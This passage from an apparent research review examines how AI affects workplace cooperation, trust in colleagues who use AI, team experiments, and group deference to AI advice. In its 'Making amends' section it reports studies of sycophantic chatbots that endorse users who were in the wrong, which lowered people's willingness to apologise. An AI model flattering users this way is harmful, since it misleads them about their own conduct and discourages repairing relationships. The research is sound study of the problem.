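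How an AI behaves also affects how much people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds and knew whether that partner was an AI. They cooperated as much with AI agents that acted fairly as they did with humans, but less with agents that were selfish or that almost always cooperated.

### Asking a chatbot whether to punish

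A reviewer who has caught a colleague shirking might ask a chatbot whether to report her, and the answer could depend on whether the chatbot uses a reasoning model. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer directly with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps first. Each model played several one-off games, 100 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed in 96 of 100 public goods games, while its reasoning model o1 contributed in 20.

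The reasoning model also punished less. When another player had wronged a third party, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98% of games and o1 in 59%. When the model itself was the victim, GPT-4o punished in 13% of games and o1 in 4%. Google's models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished less than its counterpart as a victim but more as a bystander.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado tested the effect of reasoning alone by making GPT-4o reason through 15 steps before deciding. Its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. They ran this test only on cooperation, so the evidence that reasoning reduces punishment is weaker than the evidence that it reduces cooperation.

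These results describe models, not people. They would matter for a team only if members asked such models for advice, the advice matched how the models play, and the members followed it. If all this happened in a group of four with one free rider, the lower pair of figures would apply, because the other three members are victims themselves. If each of the three decided independently at GPT-4o's rate, at least one would punish the free rider 34% of the time. At o1's rate, this would happen 12% of the time. The fall in contributions from 96% to 20% would do far more damage, because it would leave hardly any cooperation for punishment to protect.

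Newer models behave somewhat differently. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one, and they often explained refusing to cooperate as a response to exploitation. In the last round against a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. But refusing to cooperate raised a model's own pay in any given round, so this game does not show whether the models would give anything up to punish a partner.

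In games that include costly punishment, models often use it, but badly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that punishment occurred in a median of 97% of runs across eleven models. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment, the reverse of what Fehr and Gächter saw in people. One reason may be that models punish the wrong members. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), higher contributors generally received more punishment, although a model with 32 billion parameters tended to punish low contributors. The paper describes this result as a secondary observation that needs replication.

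Some models avoid having group members punish each other. In 30 runs in *Internal vs. External* (2026), AI agents discussing their group's rules never proposed that members pay to punish each other. They suggested penalties for an overseer to administer instead. An agent in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) declined to punish because it might start a cycle of retaliation. A cautious human adviser might say the same, and it could be good advice, since complaining to a manager is sometimes wiser than shunning a colleague.

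The models' behaviour also depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o cooperated almost every time in Li and Shirado's one-off game, but *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reports that a set of OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, did not cooperate until they could exchange messages. A reviewer who asks two chatbots, or words one question two ways, may get opposite advice about her colleague.

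### Making amends

After her colleagues confront her, the reviewer who approved the file unread might describe the quarrel to a chatbot, which may well take her side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose community had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

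The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical AI for eight turns. Participants rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how flattering replies changed those ratings relative to critical replies.

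| | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect was smallest in the live chat, which is closest to real use, but still clear. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

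The researchers looked for neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval, so the experiments compared only flattering and critical replies. They show that the two kinds of reply lead to different outcomes, but not how much flattery discouraged apologies or how much criticism encouraged them. If criticism accounted for much of the difference, a frank assistant could help a team settle its quarrels. But participants might not choose a frank assistant, since they rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more willing to use the flattering assistant again.

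Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. A flattering friend could do the same harm, but the AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and letters after one conversation, so we don't know whether the participants later apologised. They also looked at only one side of each conflict. At the bank, the colleague who made the accusation may consult a chatbot too. If it also endorses her account, both people may become more confident that they are right, and the third reviewer will have to calm them both down.

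### The experiment nobody has run

There appears to be no published experiment in which members of a human group had AI assistants and could pay to punish human free riders. The closest is *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, in which the people who might act selfishly received advice but the punishers did not.

A direct test could use the 20-token public goods game with a punishment stage, played for ten rounds by fixed groups of four. One set of groups would have no AI. In a second set, each member could privately consult a chatbot before contributing and before punishing. In a third, software would tell the whole group which members seemed to be contributing too little. In a fourth, members could let an AI assign their punishment points. Half the groups in each set should be able to talk, because in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments, communication was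 the best predictor of whether punishment helped or hurt.

The researchers would need to compare how many punishment points people assigned for the same shortfall in each condition. Total punishment would not be enough, because if the chatbots led people to contribute less, there would be more free riding to punish, and the total could rise even though members had become more tolerant. The researchers should also record how often people punished full contributors, what the group earned after the cost of punishment, and whether those punished gave more in the next round.

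If contributions varied as much as the intervals in Makovi and colleagues' punishment condition suggest, detecting a difference of 2 tokens between two conditions would take about 420 people, and detecting a difference of 1 token would take about 1,700. Switching the assistants off after the fifth round, as Shirado and colleagues did with automatic steering, would show whether members go back to confronting free riders themselves.

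## How people judge colleagues who use AI

Colleagues can penalize someone without accusing them of anything, by trusting them less. In several experiments, people trusted someone less as soon as they learned that the person had used AI, whether or not the work was good.

### The same work, with and without AI

Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman published six studies of how people judge colleagues who use AI in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. Five were economic games in which supervisors chose whether to trust an employee's report, with their own money at stake. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the report. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that supervisors trusted employees who had worked without AI 68% of the time and employees who had used it 24% of the time. The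 first two studies had 392 and 601 participants. In the sixth, academic advisers assessed real work by graduate students, as Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

A modest difference in beliefs can produce a very large difference in trust, so the gap of 44 percentage points does not mean that supervisors thought the AI-assisted reports were far worse. Suppose a supervisor gains 1 point by relying on a sound report and loses 4 by relying on a faulty one. She should rely on a report only if it is at least 80% likely to be sound. If she thinks 85% of unaided reports and 75% of AI-assisted reports are sound, she will rely on all of the unaided reports and none of the AI-assisted ones.

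Supervisors trusted AI users less even when the employer allowed AI. The two press accounts disagree about whether this was also true when the employer actively encouraged it. Tangermann writes that the penalty still applied, while Blizovsky reports that it shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Blizovsky's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and includes the researchers' own chart of the effect of company policy. However, a penalty that is not statistically significant may still exist.

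Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied what people infer about the user. Their four preregistered experiments had 4,439 participants. People who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to see them as lazier and less competent than people who imagined using ordinary software did. They were right to expect this, because other participants did rate employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent. Needing help was not the whole problem. Participants judged AI users more harshly than people who had turned to a colleague or to other software, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*

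The penalty shrank or disappeared when the person judging often used AI, or when AI clearly suited the task and its usefulness offset the impression of laziness. In a simulated hiring decision, managers who did not use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who did, but managers who often used it preferred candidates who used it too. Experience had a weaker effect in George Fox University (2026), where people who knew a lot about AI and used it heavily were slightly more willing to trust colleagues who used it, but still favoured non-users in more of the scenarios.

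People also mark down AI users when they can inspect the work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers assessed Python code that another engineer had supposedly written. Everyone saw the same code, but those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. This figure is not comparable with the fall from 68% to 24%, because it measures a change in ratings rather than in a yes-or-no choice.

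### Admitting it or being found out

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every experiment, disclosing AI use lowered trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor about 16% less after learning of AI use in grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer about 20% less after a similar disclosure.

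*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that trust in people who disclosed using AI fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Participants who liked technology also lost trust in the user, but to a lesser degree.

Someone who is sure to be caught using AI is therefore better off admitting it. If a person loses D in trust by disclosing her AI use and E by being exposed, hiding it loses her less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below D/E. If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, a person who cares only about her reputation will keep quiet unless she thinks she is at least 50% likely to be caught. A team can make hiding less attractive by treating people who are found out more harshly or people who admit it more mildly, and the second is probably easier to arrange.

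People may also hide AI use to keep the credit for their work. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a woman who spent more than a year speeding up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager then asked her to present the project to senior leaders as if the chatbot Claude had done it.

### Poor work passed on to others

In the experiments above, either the work was the same with or without AI, or the judges never assessed it. In offices, AI-assisted work is sometimes bad. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines "workslop" as poorly checked AI output that colleagues must spend significant effort interpreting or correcting. At the bank, a reviewer might save an hour by giving a colleague a fluent four-page case summary that leaves out the one payment that matters, and the colleague might then lose two hours correcting it.

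The term became popular through a 2025 survey by researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching and other workplace services. Of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. They estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. About half of these recipients saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy. BetterUp has a commercial interest in persuading employers that AI is straining relations among their staff, so the estimates of lost time in particular deserve some caution.

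The bigger problem is that the survey asked about work that was both poor and made by AI, and recipients usually had to guess whether AI had written it. Someone who dislikes AI may blame a chatbot for a colleague's own sloppy memo, or find fault with a decent memo because it sounds like a chatbot. The survey also misses good AI-assisted work that nobody recognises as such. Even a careful and honest respondent cannot say how she would have judged the same memo had she believed a person wrote it.

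Reports from AI users suggest that some of the complaints are justified. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 41% of workers said they used AI at work, and 44% of those, or about 18% of all workers, described their output as "AI slop". Unlike recipients, these workers know whether they used AI, but they may have fixed the output before anyone else saw it.

### When colleagues cannot tell

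For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The interviews took place in December 2024 and January 2025. Many of the interviewees removed signs of AI from their work. The researchers call this concealment when people did it because they feared what others would think, and critique when they rewrote the AI's draft because they thought it was not good enough.

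A trainee solicitor kept quiet about using AI because her older colleagues looked down on it. A cybersecurity engineer did not want to admit using it while her employer's rules were still in draft. She suspected that everybody used AI but "no one is saying it to each other". A social media manager solved a colleague's spreadsheet problem with an AI tool and never told her. "She thought I was a genius," he said. A software engineer did not mention his AI use either, but he was not hiding it. He said that nobody at his workplace cared how people got the job done.

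Someone checking polished text may not be able to tell whether the writer reviewed the draft critically or only hid the use of AI. One lecturer had guidelines for spotting AI use by students, including a list of suspicious words such as "delves" and "underscores", and he used the list to clean up his own writing because he wanted to keep his own voice. A person who had not read the draft at all could delete the same words and leave the errors in.

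The interviews show why people hide their AI use, but not how common hiding it is, because only 19 people were interviewed and all were regular users. Xia and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of employees did not tell their employers about their AI use.

An example shows how much hidden AI use could matter to an oversight team. Suppose the three reviewers handle 100 files a week, 50 of them with a chatbot's help. Errors occur in 10% of the AI-assisted files and 2% of the others, so there are six errors a week. The team has time to recheck 50 files, and a recheck always finds any error.

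| What the team knows | Errors caught on average | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Which files involved AI | 5 | 1 |
| Nothing, so it rechecks at random | 3 | 3 |
| Only which files careful AI users disclosed | 2.3 | 3.7 |

In the last row, careful reviewers disclose AI use in 25 files, 2% of which contain errors, while careless reviewers hide it in another 25, 18% of which contain errors. The team rechecks all the disclosed files first and then picks 25 of the rest at random. It does worse than it would with no information, because the disclosed files are among the safest.

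The numbers are invented. Partial disclosure could also help, for example if careless users left obvious traces. A bid writer in the interviews said she could easily tell when colleagues had pasted a question into ChatGPT and sent on the answer. Some people also disclose their AI use because they want someone to check the work. One accountant confirmed AI answers with senior staff or colleagues, and a human resources officer went over her AI-assisted work with her supervisor. People will probably ask for these checks less often if their team thinks less of them for asking.

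### A fair warning or a prejudice

Distrust of unchecked AI work can be a useful norm. Fahn and colleagues argue that good results are weaker evidence of effort when AI makes them easy. A supervisor who trusts an AI-assisted case summary less is therefore not necessarily prejudiced. The bid writer enforced such a norm by gently teasing colleagues who had forwarded raw AI text. They learned that she had noticed and that she expected them to think about the answer first.

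People also seem to care what AI is used for. Euronews (2025) reports a study of emails from supervisors in which 83% of employees considered the supervisor sincere when AI had helped a little, compared with 40% when it had helped a lot. Employees tended to accept AI in informative emails but much less in motivational or personal ones. A blanket dislike of AI would not explain this difference, and it makes sense to doubt the warmth of praise written by AI. However, the study used a single hypothetical scenario.

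In the experiment with the Python code, a somewhat lower rating of competence could be reasonable, because code partly written by AI is weaker evidence of the engineer's skill. This does not explain why the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that observers are more likely to suspect members of marginalised groups of using AI to cover up incompetence. Reif and colleagues, however, found no sign that an employee's age, gender or occupation changed the penalty in their experiments, so it is unclear how general this bias is.

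An employer would need error rates to know whether distrust of AI-assisted work is deserved. It could have checkers count the errors in files that the same reviewers produced with and without AI, without telling the checkers which were which. If the AI-assisted files contained no more errors, colleagues would have no good reason to recheck them more often. Twice as many errors would justify some extra suspicion, but not contempt for everyone who uses the tool.

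An experiment could separate dislike of AI from doubts about whether anyone had checked its output. Researchers would give supervisors identical reports and randomly vary whether they were described as AI-assisted. They would separately vary whether supervisors saw proof that the employee had checked every figure against the file. If that proof closed the gap in trust, the distrust would reflect concern about unchecked work. If supervisors still preferred the unaided report, despite knowing that verified reports of both kinds were equally accurate, prejudice would be the better explanation. Researchers could study workslop the same way, by randomly labeling good and bad memos as AI-assisted or unaided.

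The answer may also change with time. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that knowing who uses AI becomes less informative as the tools become standard. If every reviewer at the bank uses a chatbot, an "AI-assisted" label will not help anybody decide which files to recheck. A short note of what the reviewer verified herself would be more useful, and she would not have to admit to using AI. The team would still need to recheck some files at random, because a reviewer could claim to have verified a file she had not read.

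## Experiments with teams that do real tasks together

Most of the people in the experiments described so far divided money, judged a stranger's report or read about an imaginary colleague instead of working together. In three other experiments, people worked on a task together, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to do it with an AI. These experiments show how AI affects both the work and what people think of each other.

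### A better player joins the kitchen

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) had people play a cooking game on a Nintendo Switch. Two pairs share an on-screen kitchen and have one minute to fetch the fruit and vegetables for a recipe. Partners have to work together without running into each other or the other pair.

Bruce Kogut described the procedure in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024). Each participant first played four rounds alone so the researchers could measure their skill. Then 110 pairs played twelve rounds. After the sixth round, the game's built-in automated player replaced one member in some pairs.

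Playing alone, the automated player collected 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for the average participant, and only 3% of participants beat it. Yet in the first round after the swap, pairs with an automated player collected 8% fewer ingredients than pairs that had stayed together. The gap was half as large over the next four rounds and had closed by the sixth. Over all six rounds, pairs with an automated player collected about three fewer ingredients, a difference of 4%.

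Comparing mixed pairs with human pairs understates the loss, because the mixed pairs had a stronger member. If two players collected as much together as they did separately, a human pair would collect 12.8 ingredients a round, and a human with the automated player would collect 13.9. The mixed pairs started about 15% below 13.9. By the last round they had caught up with the human pairs but were still about 8% below 13.9, so they had recovered from the disruption without gaining anything from the automated player's greater skill. That estimate of 13.9 may be too high, though, since two fast players in a crowded kitchen can get in each other's way.

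According to Columbia Business School, people were worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more often when their team included an automated player. The researchers, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, had predicted in their *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (2019) that an AI would interfere with a team's routines, especially unspoken ones. The players could talk to each other, and the plan treats communication as part of the game, but a minute left little time to talk and the automated player could not join in.

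*Super Mario Meets AI* also gave some pairs a new human player, because any new partner upsets a routine. In Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Dell'Acqua said that a new human teammate inevitably causes some disruption too, and he described the fall and recovery as part of adjusting to a new technology.

When one pair in a kitchen got an automated player, the all-human pair beside it also collected less in the first round and accounted for half of the kitchen's total loss. According to Kogut, only an AI player disrupted the neighbouring pair in this way, which is Kogut's evidence that the AI itself did harm.

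Pairs of low and medium skill collected less after an automated player joined them, while highly skilled pairs collected slightly more. Kogut advises companies to start by partnering AI with their most skilled workers. At the bank, that would mean the reviewer who knows most. The other two ask her for help, so any time she spends adjusting to the AI would affect them too.

People in pairs with an automated player reported less trust, motivation and effort in surveys halfway through and at the end. Although the whole team earned a bonus for playing well, 84% of respondents preferred their human teammates. Participants were more suspicious of AI after playing with it than before. The score recovered within six one-minute rounds, but one survey at the end is not enough to tell whether trust had started to recover too.

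### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) gave people an AI partner that could hold a conversation, unlike the automated cook, which could not discuss who should fetch what.

In one experiment, 2,234 people in the United States made online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. 976 of them worked with another participant, and 1,258 worked with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Partners shared a page where both could write text and choose or generate a picture, with a chat window beside it. Every ten seconds the agent could send a message, rewrite a line, change the picture or wait. It could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement. Participants had 40 minutes, and they learned only afterwards whether their partner had been human.

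In this table, the numbers of advertisements follow from the published totals.

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Messages each person sent | about 20 | about 33 |
| Share of messages about the task | 36% | 45% |
| Share of messages that were social or emotional | 58% | 47% |
| Share of the text work done by the partner | 50% | 58% |
| Advertisements per person | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Advertisements per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |

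The 18% drop in interpersonal communication that Ju and Aral report for people working with an AI is a drop in the share of messages. People wrote so much more to the AI that they probably sent it more social messages in total, roughly 16 compared with 12 to a human partner. Messages about the task doubled, from about 7 to 15. Participants seem to have stayed sociable while also giving more instructions, such as asking for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk. They also made 62% fewer edits to the text themselves.

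In human pairs, each person made about 0.4 more advertisements when the share of social messages was ten percentage points higher. This link nearly disappeared when the partner was an AI. The finding is only a correlation, and pairs that work smoothly may simply have more time to chat. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that small talk between colleagues is a waste of time.

Other people then rated the advertisements on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the text of those made with an AI about a third of a point higher, and the pictures 0.13 points lower. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The researchers also ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two kinds performed about equally well. Advertisements made with an AI resembled each other more than the others did. The result for pictures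 may not hold for current models, because the participants and the agent used an image generator that is now old.

The best-known result from this experiment is that people with an AI made 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs. A human pair made more advertisements in total than a person with an AI did, but the per-worker figure divides the pair's total by two. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the AI. If a person working alone would also have made 5.8 advertisements, as people with an AI did, then the AI added nothing to the number, and the 50% measures how much two people slow each other down when they share one page.

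Another weakness of the comparison is that only 57.6% of people with human partners disagreed when the researchers asked whether their partner had been an AI. The rest were neutral or thought it had been. Some of the human pairs therefore worked with the kind of suspicion that lowered contributions in the Bonn experiment.

### A day of product development

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, reports on an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Each spent a day in 2024 in an online workshop, working on real problems from their own business unit. The AI was a chatbot that people could consult. The best proposals would go to the heads of the business units.

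The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had a commercial specialist and a research specialist, and most partners did not know each other. They met by video call, and one shared a screen. Participants came up with five ideas, then chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts graded the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

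The table gives quality and positive emotions in standard deviations, compared with people who worked alone without AI.

| | Quality | Proposals in the top tenth | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

A person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. The gain of 0.37 corresponds to a grade about 10% higher. Giving AI to a pair added 0.15 on average, which could be due to chance.

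AI also made the two kinds of specialist more alike in what they proposed. Among people who worked alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among those who had AI. Pairs without AI usually produced a proposal that leaned clearly towards either the technical or the commercial side, probably the one favoured by the more influential partner. Pairs with AI produced more proposals that fell between the two.

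Employees who seldom worked on new products benefited too. Without AI, two of them working together did no better than one working alone (a difference of 0.02), but one working with AI did considerably better (0.32). At the bank, a chatbot might help a reviewer through a type of case she rarely sees, so she would have less need to interrupt the colleague who knows it well.

Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task. Having a partner and having AI each raised these ratings, and having both raised them by nearly the sum of the two effects. People with AI also reported less anxiety, frustration and distress. The ratings measured mood on a single day and did not cover what people thought of their partners. The article also warns that less friction is not always good for a team, because some disagreement leads to better ideas.

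### Keeping the pair or splitting it up

When one person with AI can match a pair without it, an employer could see this as a gain for everyone. Managers at Procter & Gamble had complained that it was hard to schedule meetings between research and commercial specialists. With AI, a researcher can work out a sensible commercial plan before the meeting or without meeting at all, and the pairs that do meet lose nothing.

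An employer can also take this result as a reason to split up the pairs. When people have AI, working in a pair instead of alone raises quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, and two people working separately produce two proposals instead of one. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) concluded in the working-paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* that the results compel organizations to "rethink the very structure of collaborative work". The published abstract no longer includes that phrase.

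One argument the published article gives for keeping pairs is that pairs with AI produced more outstanding proposals than any other group. This advantage disappears when counted per person. If two people work separately with AI, and each has a 7.7% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, the chance that at least one does is 14.8%, compared with 15.0% for a pair with AI. These percentages are also based on small numbers, about 12 top proposals from individuals with AI and 19 from pairs with AI.

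However, two separate proposals are only as good as one excellent proposal if somebody can tell which of the two is better, and people with AI were worse at choosing among ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference, but choosing among ideas was not one of the main preregistered questions, and the comparison singles out the group that chose best.

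*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that chatbots tend to affirm an idea where a colleague would object, which may have made people too confident in their first ideas. It also suggests that people find it harder to judge ideas they did not think up themselves. The experiment tested neither explanation, but the second fits better with another of its findings. People with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than those working alone without it to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth, so flattery had not inflated their view of the final result.

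An oversight team's job is more like choosing the best of five ideas than coming up with them, so the Procter & Gamble results are a poor reason to halve a team of checkers. Pairs with AI also chose no better than individuals with AI, which suggests that keeping two people may not be enough to preserve a second opinion.

### Why the results differ

| | What the AI did | How people coordinated | Length | Main result |
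|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking game | Replaced a partner | By anticipating movements, with little time to talk | 12 one-minute rounds | Output fell, then recovered |
| Advertisements | Took the place of a human partner from the start | By chatting and editing a shared page | 40 minutes | Better text, worse pictures |
| Product development | Answered questions from one person or both | By discussion | One day | Quality rose |

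Replacing a person with AI does not by itself explain the losses in the kitchen, because people at Procter & Gamble who worked with AI instead of a colleague wrote proposals that were no worse. The difference may lie in how the AI acts. The automated cook moved on its own, and anyone who misjudged where it was going ran into it, whereas the chatbot at Procter & Gamble waited for a question. The advertising agent was in between, because it could change the page unasked but could also explain what it was doing.

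The cooking game was also the only experiment to break up an existing team. Its pairs had six rounds to develop a routine before the AI replaced one partner. The pairs in the other two experiments were mostly strangers with no routine, and nobody at Procter & Gamble knew that other participants were working under different conditions. This may be why the cooking game's players resented the AI, while people in the Procter & Gamble workshop, who had received it as a new tool, enjoyed it.

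The length of an experiment matters because disruption can be brief. In the kitchen game, the loss disappeared after five minutes of play. If a pair at Procter & Gamble had lost ten minutes to confusion over who should type the prompts, their grade for a full day's work would hardly have changed. Disruption could also last longer in an office than in the kitchen, because colleagues don't repeat the same one-minute task and so have fewer chances to learn what the AI will do.

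These explanations are plausible but untested, since the experiments differ in all these ways at once. To separate the first two, a researcher could have pairs make advertisements together for 20 minutes, then leave some pairs unchanged, give both partners in others the AI as an assistant, and replace one partner with the AI in the rest. If only the last group did worse, the loss would come from replacing a partner rather than working with AI.

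At the bank, giving all three reviewers a chatbot would resemble the workshop. Having an AI replace a reviewer who has left would be more like the kitchen, particularly if reviewers often hand cases to each other at short notice. In that case the manager should expect some disruption at first and look for it in neighbouring teams too.

### Errors and shirking

All three experiments judged teams mainly by what they produced, which can hide a change in how people treat each other. The drivers in the experiment by Shirado and colleagues earned more with automatic steering even as they stopped taking turns. None of the experiments measured whether people caught a partner's mistake or pointed it out, or what they did about a partner who did too little work. The players in the kitchen had no way to sanction a lazy partner, and two strangers at Procter & Gamble had little reason to sanction each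 other when they would finish working together that evening.

In Ju and Aral's experiment, people who realised that their partner was an AI made somewhat more edits to the text than people who did not. They may have been correcting the AI's mistakes or changing wording that was already fine. To find out which, researchers could have the partner insert a wrong figure from the think tank's report into the text and count how often people corrected it before submitting. They would need to compare an AI partner with a human partner instructed to insert the same error, and tell people which they had. In the original experiment, human pairs had to confirm each advertisement together, whereas a person working with the AI submitted it alone, so the new experiment should also vary whether a second person has to approve the text.

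To study sanctions, researchers could add costly punishment to the same set-up and give only some of the human pairs an AI assistant. Researchers have already recorded and transcribed what the pairs at Procter & Gamble said to each other, so they could answer a simpler question without a new experiment. They could count how often one colleague objected to the other's idea and check whether this happened less when the pair had AI.

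## Disagreeing with colleagues when AI has given an answer

"Speaking up" can mean contradicting an AI, a colleague, or a colleague who relied on the AI, and AI could make some of these easier and others harder. Suppose a bank's AI recommends a refund, and one reviewer thinks the customer is lying. If nobody else has looked at the case, she only has to contradict the software. If a colleague has read the file and also wants to pay, she has to contradict him as well. If he approved the refund because the AI recommended it, her objection also suggests that he did not do his job.

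### Groups that followed a risk score

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared people deciding alone with small groups. The 326 online participants read profiles of real defendants in Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Of these, 93 answered alone and 233 worked in groups of two or three, who had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that several American states have used. COMPAS was right in only 57% of the cases in the pool, so its advice was probably far weaker than a current AI model's would be.

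| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Answered correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy was not significantly better.

Simple voting, with the AI breaking ties, could produce almost the same figures even if people in groups are no less willing to contradict an AI. If each person independently sided with the AI 60% of the time, as people did alone, a group of three deciding by majority vote would follow it 65% of the time. A pair would disagree 48% of the time, and if it let the AI settle every disagreement, it would follow the AI 84% of the time. The experiment had 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, so the average would be 74%, close to the 73% that Chiang and colleagues observed. The chat logs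 show that some groups did use the AI to break ties. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. Comparing the pairs with the groups of three would test this explanation.

An oversight team should not let the AI settle disagreements between reviewers. When two reviewers disagree about a case, that is a good reason to look at it more closely, and the team ignores this warning if it lets the AI decide.

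Working in a group had some benefits. People who correctly overruled the AI were more confident in their answer when they did so as a group (4.09 on a scale from 1 to 5) than alone (3.81). Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, compared with 1.8 points for groups. However, this was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly. After learning the right answers, participants divided credit and responsibility between themselves, the AI and any teammates. Group members gave the AI slightly more credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but the two did not differ significantly in how much they blamed it for wrong ones.

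All the groups had the AI's prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether it made members less willing to contradict each other. Testing this would require groups that discussed the same cases without the prediction.

Giving an AI an equal vote does not guarantee it much influence. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) formed ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI, to rank three student essays. All three members had an equal vote, and a hidden human operator controlled when the AI spoke. The teachers valued the AI's opinion but treated it as secondary, because the AI could not follow the discussion or take their arguments into account. A current chatbot can do both, so people might give its opinion more weight. In early trials of the study's AI, people complained that it stated its conclusions so bluntly that they sounded like a "reference answer",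 so the researchers had it speak less confidently when its underlying model was unsure.

### A second opinion from a colleague

Someone may find it easier to contradict the AI if a colleague doubts it too. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that was right about 15 of 20 reviews. Some also saw the answer of another online worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer.

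In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions from another worker made participants follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Even when the other worker usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers and rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the two changes together would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points, although the experiment found no significant difference in accuracy.

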